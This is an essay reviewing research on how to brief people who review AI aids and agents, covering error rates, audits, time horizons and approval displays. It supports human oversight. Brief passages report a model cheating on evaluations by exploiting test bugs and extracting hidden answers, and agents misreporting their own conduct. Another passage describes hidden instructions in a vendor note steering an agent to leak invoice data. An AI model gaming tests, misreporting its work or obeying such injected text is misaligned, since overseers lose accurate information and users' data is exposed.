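| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit no description | 0% | 63% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved mainly on topics that the descriptions named. They got worse on some related topics, apparently because they applied the descriptions too broadly. After learning that the AI was weak at mathematics, they doubted it more on statistics and machine learning, where it did well. They also learned that it was strong at sociology and then trusted it on moral scenarios, where it did badly.

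The overall improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Five of the 20 questions fitted no description, and the correct response to these was "uncertain". Participants got none of them right before seeing the descriptions and 63% right afterwards. If these questions counted towards the overall score, they alone raised it by about 16 percentage points (a quarter of 63). The average gain was 11 points for participants with graduate-level training in computer science and 20 points for the others, so much of it may have come from learning when to answer "uncertain". The study also had no control group to show how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions twice.

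The study shows that people can learn which topics to be wary of, and that they often misjudge where a topic ends. It cannot show that the participants would have caught the AI's mistakes, because they never saw its answers.

### Showing the pattern beside the case

If an aid tells reviewers when a case fits a pattern of errors, they don't have to recognise the pattern themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 crowd workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. One group worked alone, and a second saw a simulated AI's answers. A third saw the answers and, whenever the AI did badly on that type of case, a short description of its record, such as that it was 20% accurate on these cases.

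Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in the first difficult group, and one of the five in the second. The difficult hotel reviews, for instance, were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks.

On the hotel reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate on the satellite images, where people already got about 90% right without help. But the comparison that matters for a disclosure is with people who had the AI without the descriptions, and there was no significant difference in overall accuracy between those two groups on any task.

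The descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six difficult groups, two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell these apart on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers. Adding the descriptions brought their accuracy back up.

The hotel review results are more puzzling, because the descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy on either group of difficult reviews. A review is either real or fake, so when the AI is only 20% accurate, someone who always chooses the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A better note might have read, "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this one. Choose the other answer unless you have a good reason not to."

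This fits Cabrera and colleagues' advice that descriptions should be few, short and easy to remember, cover common or serious failures, and explain both when to doubt the AI and how to correct it.

Ideally, developers would fix a known failure instead of warning people about it. But Cabrera and colleagues point out that a fix can require a lot of new training data, and that fixing one problem in a neural network sometimes causes others.

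### Showing errors without naming a pattern

Employers might prefer to let reviewers discover an aid's weaknesses by examining some of its mistakes. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 people who also had to spot fake hotel reviews. Most of them did a debugging exercise between two sets of ten reviews. They were shown eight more reviews in which the AI had highlighted the words behind its verdict. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed.

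Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% in the groups that did the exercise. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 28% of the time after the exercise, down from 34%. They adopted right advice less often (30%, down from 38%) and were no better at resisting wrong advice. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, among people who saw the AI's worst performances first, and He and colleagues warn against giving users a bad first impression of the AI.

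The exercise may have made the AI look worse than it was. Its verdict was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise, but on only two of every ten in the rest of the experiment. People already underestimated it, guessing on average that it was right on fewer than six reviews in ten when it was right on eight. An employer that shows reviewers a selection of mistakes should therefore also tell them how rare such mistakes are.

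However, the experiment doesn't establish that the exercise caused the decline. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups. People may just have been tired by the second set, since sessions averaged 51 minutes. Exposing an aid's weaknesses could lead to underreliance, and that risk is worth planning for, but this experiment is weak evidence of it.

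### Errors that the list leaves out

A list of failure patterns might make reviewers less careful with cases that aren't on it. Being somewhat less careful is reasonable. A radiologist who knows about the calcium pattern can expect 34 errors in the other 960 scans, an error rate of 3.5% instead of 6.4%. With the costs in Lijo's example, the best checking time for those scans falls from about ten minutes to seven. But the radiologist might check them for much less time than that, or not at all.

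This matters more when the patterns cover few of the errors. Stringham and colleagues found only one pattern in GPT-4o's errors, and 89% of the errors fell outside it.

Cabrera and colleagues found signs that people relax on undescribed cases. People who saw descriptions of the difficult cases seemed to rely more on the AI for the ordinary ones, perhaps because its mistakes now looked predictable. On the ordinary hotel reviews, they were about 21 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, while people who had the AI without descriptions were about 14 points more accurate. The difference between the two groups with the AI was not significant. Relying more on the AI helped here because it was right on 95% of ordinary cases. Each person saw only one undescribed error, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people became more likely to miss such errors.

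In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing one kind of aid failure affects how people check for another. In their simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, an aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. They told all 23 engineering students in the analysis that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, about half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

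When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 18% of the students with this experience overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. But experiencing missed faults made no difference to how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses, and about three-quarters of each group accepted a wrong diagnosis near the end. It is mildly reassuring that their attention to diagnoses did not fall. However, the experiment was small, and it tested experience of failures rather than a written list of them.

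Researchers have tested lists more directly with drivers. Cars with driver assistance can steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. For *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues put 47 people in a driving simulator. One group had no training, another learned about situations where the system would not work, and the third learned about the driver's responsibility while using it. Everyone then faced eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision. The training had covered only some of these events.

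Drivers taught the system's limitations took over more slowly than drivers with no training. Drivers taught about their responsibility took over faster than those taught the limitations. When nothing on the road hinted at trouble ahead, the responsibility group also made fewer glances away from the road lasting three seconds or more than either of the other groups. This suggests that a list of limitations can do harm. However, the slower takeovers were found for events in general, so they do not show that drivers neglected the unlisted events in particular.

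In an earlier study that did not involve driving, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) found no difference between the two kinds of training in people's knowledge of the system or in how much they intended to rely on it. Both lowered trust in situations where the system might not work. The harm from the list appeared only when researchers measured what drivers did. DeGuzman (2023) adds that a driver-assistance system may have too many limitations for anyone to learn and remember.

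Learning about a failure can also make people more careful in general. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), several people who used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) reported checking later tasks more carefully after encountering or hearing about a failure. These are self-reports, and a single surprising failure may affect people differently from a list of failures that looks complete.

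A direct test would give half of the reviewers a list of some, but not all, of the aid's errors and compare how many unlisted errors each half caught. None of the experiments described here on reviewing AI answers did this.

### When the model changes

Failure patterns also go out of date. On the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found one pattern for GPT-4o, five for GPT-3.5, and between four and seven for three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3. An employer that replaces one model with another therefore cannot assume the old list of patterns still applies.

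An outdated list of the aid's errors can do more harm than no list. Suppose an update stops the CT tool from flagging most calcium deposits. It now flags only 12 spots that look like deposits, and 10 of them are real bleeds. A radiologist who had learned from the list to dismiss such flags would avoid two false alarms but miss 10 bleeds. If the list had instead taught the radiologist to take a second look, the extra checks would take only a few minutes. Employers should therefore describe error patterns as reasons to check, unless they are confident that the aid will stay the same.

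Cabrera and colleagues propose giving users new descriptions with each new version of a model, and Stringham and colleagues want automatic methods partly so that developers can find new patterns quickly. Neither group tested what reviewers do with an old list after an update, or how quickly they adopt a new one. Reviewers may be slow to drop a warning that no longer applies. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments, people given a reliability figure that was too low still underestimated the aid after using it for four days.

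## What a reliability figure means for an AI agent

A CT tool gives one output per scan, so its accuracy rate is the share of scans it gets right. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it produces a result. An agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, might take 50 actions for each supplier, such as opening invoices, matching them to orders, entering amounts and sending payments. If the vendor calls this agent 99% reliable, that could mean that 99% of its actions are right, that it completes 99% of its tasks correctly, or that it does nothing harmful in 99% of its tasks. The figure is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know which of these the vendor measured.

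### From actions to finished tasks

If an agent takes 50 actions to complete a task, each action has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The table shows the chance of an error-free task for other success rates and numbers of actions.

| Actions that are right | 10-action task | 50-action task | 200-action task |
|---|---|---|---|
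| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

For 99% of the 50-action tasks to be free of errors, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 actions.

Errors often aren't independent, though. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single early mistake can cascade through the rest of a task. If the payment agent opens the wrong supplier's file at action 3, it may carry out the remaining 47 actions perfectly on the wrong file. A vendor could report that 98% of the task's actions were right by counting only the original mistake, or 4% by counting the 47 later actions as mistakes too.

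Errors come in groups when they share a cause, such as a misread instruction. In 100 tasks of 50 actions each, a 1% error rate means 50 wrong actions. These would affect about 40 tasks if they were scattered at random, but only ten if ten misunderstandings each caused five errors in a separate task. The agent may also notice a mistake and undo it, so the task still succeeds. For these reasons, an employer can't work out how many tasks fail from the error rate per action and has to count the failed tasks directly.

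The rate a reviewer needs also depends on when they check. With independent errors, a reviewer who checks after every ten actions will find something wrong in about 10% of batches, while one who waits until the end will find something wrong in about 40% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, either with one check at the end or with checks during the task, timed using a model of how long it takes to find and redo mistakes. Checking during the task reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

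### The same task on another day

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If both attempt each task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33 (100 × 0.8^5). For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the share of tasks an agent completes on every run alongside its average success rate.

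Whether an agent fails consistently or at random matters to reviewers because they can learn to recognize consistent failures. Random failures have no pattern to learn, but the employer can run the agent twice and have someone check the cases where the results differ. Running it twice would not expose a mistake the agent makes every time.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. The other, τ-bench, supplied 26 customer service tasks, such as changing an airline booking. They measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every task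 would score 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of the instructions. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, and over that time overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the 15 models tested did not include the newest ones. But a vendor who has run each test once, with one wording, doesn't know how consistent the agent is.

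### Frequency and severity of harm

An agent can finish its task and still do harm along the way, for example by sending one supplier's bank details to another. Rabanser and colleagues therefore counted the tasks in which an agent broke a rule, and rated the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

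Even this score can leave a reviewer unable to tell frequent minor violations from rare severe ones. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. Few employers would consider an agent that sends some payment notices late as safe as one that sometimes pays the wrong account. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can conceal rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises against any composite score and recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors, how often the agent attempted prohibited actions, and how often those attempts were blocked.

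On τ-bench, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. A language model judged what counted as a violation, so these results also depend on how reliable the judge was.

### Longer tasks

Even a carefully measured success rate applies only to tasks of similar length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, so it reflects how hard the task is, not how long the agent works on it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about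 every 3.6 months.

To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time each task takes people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on METR's results. The middle column below comes from the curve through those two points. The last column shows what would happen if the agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work.

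| Time a skilled person needs | Success on the fitted curve | Success with a constant chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

On the fitted curve, the agent fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant chance of error would imply. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

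The curve is only an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

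A 27-hour horizon is impressive, but it is measured at a 50% success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept without review. The 80% horizon of today's best models would be about five hours if the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. GPT-5's fitted curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but the curve is unreliable that far from the middle.

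The estimates are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. So we know more about how fast agents are improving than about what any one agent can do, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

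### Which actions to check

Employers often use software to flag an agent's suspicious actions for a person to review. Suppose a payment agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of which are wrong, and the software flags 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |
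| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

As with the airport scanner, the reviewer needs the figures in the last column (14% for flagged actions and 0.2% for the others), not the checker's 80% and 5%. The reviewer will find one error for every seven flagged actions checked and one for every 471 of the others.

These rates suit a reviewer who approves single actions, but one who signs off whole tasks needs different rates. The 10,000 actions make up 200 tasks of 50 actions each. If errors and flags are independent from one action to the next, about 95% of tasks will contain at least one flag, and 41% of those tasks will contain an error. Only 0.2% of unflagged actions are wrong, but about 10% of tasks without any flags will contain an error, so a reviewer who relies on the 0.2% figure and signs off every unflagged task will let those errors through.

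### How many audits support a rate

An employer can estimate an agent's error rate by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of its finished tasks. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n tasks is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

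| Audited tasks, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 352 | 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that has completed 30 tasks without an error could still be wrong almost one time in ten. In Lijo's example, checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below 0.85%, the break-even rate. He calculates that it takes 352 clean audits to show that the rate is that low.

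Even a good agent would often fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the limit, would get through 352 audits without an error only about a quarter of the time. If the employer plans instead to allow one error, it needs about 560 audits.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error. If auditors miss one in five, 352 clean audits show only that the true error rate is below about 1.1%. The audited cases must also be independent. Checking 352 actions from seven tasks is much weaker evidence than checking 352 independent cases, since one misunderstanding can affect a whole task. Finally, the audited tasks must be the kind the agent will do, because a clean record on domestic invoices shows little about foreign ones.

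Audits can hardly establish how often an agent makes rare, severe errors. To show that an agent pays the wrong account in fewer than one task in 10,000, an employer would need to audit about 30,000 tasks and find no wrong payments. A reviewer who hears that severe errors "have not occurred" should ask how many tasks were checked.

### Benchmarks and workplaces

Vendors seldom have hundreds of audits from a customer's own office, so they may quote benchmark results instead. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's human testers also lacked an employee's background knowledge, so a task that took them two hours might take an experienced employee less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

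The gap remains with the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new METR tests also required models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

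Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at 80% success, time horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam converted scores from a capability index into time horizons instead of using direct measurements, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a benchmark rate would mislead reviewers even if the true multiple were much smaller.

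Mistakes in a benchmark can make the rate too high or too low. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. The agents were considerably more accurate on those 26 tasks.

Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. An employer should ask a vendor how it counted cheating attempts, because an agent that cheats on a test at work produces wrong output that looks right.

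### How soon the figure goes out of date

Suppose an employer measures an agent's success on a certain kind of task at 50% and always switches to the best available model. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps the shape it had for GPT-5, the success rate on those tasks will rise to 64% after one doubling and to 87% after a year, when horizons will be ten times as long. Reviewers still using the original figure by then would expect almost four times as many failures as there are.

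The failure rate may not fall, though, if people give better agents longer tasks. An agent with a ten-hour horizon fails as often on ten-hour tasks as an agent with a one-hour horizon does on one-hour tasks. The old rate might then still be roughly right, but it would apply to different work, and a mistake in a ten-hour task will probably be harder to find.

Auditing 352 tasks at ten a day would also take seven weeks, almost half of one doubling period. If the employer changes models in the eighth week, the audits no longer show how reliable its agent is.

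The employer can save some of that work by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and checking which results changed. Suppose the old version always completed 90 of 100 tasks, and the new one always completes 94. The new version might complete ten tasks that the old one failed, and fail six that the old one completed. The overall gain could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers' experience of the old version would mislead them on those six tasks.

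The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues give the examples of a company moving its database and a supplier changing its data format. They recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

### Agents' reports about themselves

Agents would need much less auditing if they could accurately report how well they had done. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent, after each task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Stated confidence matched average success rates much better in recent models, especially Claude models, than in older ones. But an agent can be well calibrated in this sense without being less confident when it fails. Recent models were generally better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but they showed no clear improvement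 on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

The τ-bench result is more encouraging, but it comes from only 26 tasks, and an employer cannot assume that its own work is more like those tasks than like the ones in GAIA.

An employer can test an agent's stated confidence by comparing it with audit results. Better agents require more audits, because the test compares failures with successes and better agents fail less often. If an agent errs on 2% of tasks, the employer will find only about seven failures in 352 audits, too few to show reliably whether the agent's confidence drops when it is wrong.

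Self-ratings also depend on the agent reporting honestly, and agents have sometimes misreported their own conduct, as ABC News reported in October 2026. An agent's summary of its work therefore needs checking like its other output. A log of every payment and file change is better evidence of what the agent did, if other software keeps the log and the agent cannot edit it.

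## Briefing people who review AI agents

Most experiments so far have asked people, often students or crowd workers, to make short, repeated judgements with one right answer. Someone reviewing an AI agent may get a summary of an hour's work or a request for permission to send a single file, and the next case may be nothing like it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people often assume findings about reviewing suggestions also hold for autonomous actions, but that researchers have rarely tested this.

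An overall error rate does not identify which action to doubt, whether the aid is a contrast detector or an agent. It is less certain that people will respond to the rate in the same way in both cases. Unlike the students who classified ships, reviewers of agents seldom learn whether each output was right, so a stated rate may influence them for longer. It may also be harder to act on, because they first have to work out what the agent did.

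### Errors that people miss in an agent's log

The most detailed evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps in a log with screenshots. They asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetizer recipes, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

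The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three types of handmade summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

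For the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and linked it to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
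| Correct decisions | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted two more correct answers. One possible reason for the misplaced confidence is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had logged as met, even when the log was wrong.

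*HANSEL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a display that lets reviewers open and use the web pages an agent relied on. With the display, its 14 participants finished correctly answered tasks in 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds without it, and their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 instead of 4.82. They submitted the right answer 82% of the time with the display and 75% without it, a difference that was not significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, the figures were 68% and 61%. Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

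Some results are more favourable. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that a visual version of a coding agent's log helped 20 experienced users understand what the agent had done and locate its errors. But the users answered set questions about each log, which may be easier than deciding unprompted whether the work is acceptable.

In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people had a coding agent write short Python functions. Two of each person's six tasks contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. People still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

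In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than accept the passed checks, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own code. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 2 of the other 31. Better programmers probably chose better tests, which would explain some of this gap, but the gap still suggests that the choice of what to check matters more than whether people check at all.

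The timing of checks also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that checks during a task saved about 29% of the total time if the agent's error came early and 2% if it came in the middle, but added 4.5% if it came late. Because participants had to repair the errors, these results do not show whether people would miss fewer errors by checking sooner.

### What a permission request leaves out

Many reviewers never read a log and see only a request to approve the agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing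 in the request looks wrong.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Different groups saw different amounts of information. The values of d′ and c come from each group's overall rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16 s |
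| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23 s |
| These details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33 s |

Reviewers who saw more information became stricter, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. General statements about an aid have seldom achieved this. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Explaining the combined effect of those facts may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the estimated 8-percentage-point benefit over the plain log ran from a 20-point benefit to a 4-point harm. Even with the best display, reviewers approved a quarter of the unsafe requests.

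In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that overreached.

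For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant. All seven overreaching actions were among those ten, so 70% of the referred actions were overreaching. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Nobody had told them the 70% figure, and it would be useful to know whether telling them would have made them more careful.

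A briefing cannot help reviewers who no longer read the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an employer should not take it as evidence that reviewers are satisfied with the agent's work.

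### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2026 appears to have measured how many of an agent's right and wrong actions reviewers approve after being told how often it errs. Rabanser and colleagues list as open the closely related question of whether measured reliability figures calibrate users' trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence.

The closest experiment is in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). Its 26 participants played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Half of them saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but the researchers analysed both halves together, so the results don't show whether the scores had any effect. Participants who had played badly often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the result.

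Two experiments on language models show that warnings can have little effect or the wrong one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Another format led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested live warnings about risky AI output. Users rated many of the warnings helpful, but their direct scrutiny of the output did not increase significantly overall.

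An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, predicted a 73% chance of success for finished work, but only 35% of that work was right.

### A sample briefing

Suppose an online marketplace refunds its suppliers when it has charged them too much in fees. An agent reads each claim, compares it with the invoice, works out the refund and prepares the payment, which a person then approves or rejects. Auditors have thoroughly checked 1,000 of the agent's refunds and found that 20 were wrong. The table compares a weak briefing for reviewers with a fuller one. All the figures are invented.

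| Item | Weak briefing | Fuller briefing | Evidence that the fuller item helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | "98% accurate" | "Wrong on 2 of 700 refunds for double charges, 6 of 200 for wrong fee rates and 12 of 100 for partly returned orders." | Some, from other aids |
| Flags | None | "Of 60 refunds that the software flagged, 15 were wrong. Of the other 940, 5 were wrong." | Some, from other aids |
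| Failure pattern | "May err on unusual invoices" | "If we have already refunded part of an invoice, the agent often refunds the full amount again. It was wrong on 10 of 25 such refunds." | Mixed, from other aids |
| What has not been tested | None | "Refunds above €10,000 and claims in languages other than English. Work these out yourself." | Conjecture |
| Date and version | None | "Audit of September and October 2026, agent version 4.2. Do not use these figures for another version." | Conjecture |
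| What to check each time | None | "Open the invoice in the accounts system. Look for earlier refunds. Compare the bank account with the supplier's record." | Some, from agents |

The separate rates show that refunds for partly returned orders are about 40 times as likely to be wrong as refunds for double charges. Reviewers might not guess this, since participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected to check it less, although agents frequently failed at it. Separate rates might help reviewers catch more wrong refunds, but this is conjecture, and they hardly improved performance in the drone experiment. The error rate for partly returned orders is based on only 100 refunds, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

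Auditors have to count the agent's errors before reviewers correct them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) requires this distinction when judging how much autonomy an agent deserves. If the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 refunds and reviewers catch 15, 99.5% of the refunds that reach suppliers are right. An employer who put that figure in the briefing would credit the agent with the reviewers' work and give reviewers a reason to do less of it.

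Telling reviewers the separate error rates for flagged and unflagged cases could save the most time. With the costs in Lijo's example, reviewers who knew only the overall 2% error rate would spend 4.3 minutes on each refund. They would need about 72 hours for 1,000 refunds and would still miss eight or nine errors. Reviewers who knew the two rates would spend 17 minutes on each flagged refund and none on the others. They would need 17 hours and miss five or six errors. If the three routine checks found errors ten times as fast as the checks in Lijo's example, it would be worth spending almost a minute on them even for unflagged refunds.

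The failure pattern covers half of the errors but only 25 refunds, and reviewers can recognise it without knowing the right answer. It would probably be best to describe the pattern in an on-screen message whenever an invoice has an earlier refund, although such messages had mixed results in the hotel review and woodpecker tasks. Because the agent was right on 15 of the 25 refunds, the message should ask reviewers to check the refund rather than reject it.

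Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what an audit left out. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some reason for doubt, since its participants knew that the automatic checks were only basic and still missed most of the defects. The warning may have helped somewhat, but the study had no uninformed group for comparison. Because a warning may not be enough, the fuller briefing also tells reviewers to work out untested refunds independently. The date and version show reviewers when the figures are out of date, though whether they would take notice is also unknown.

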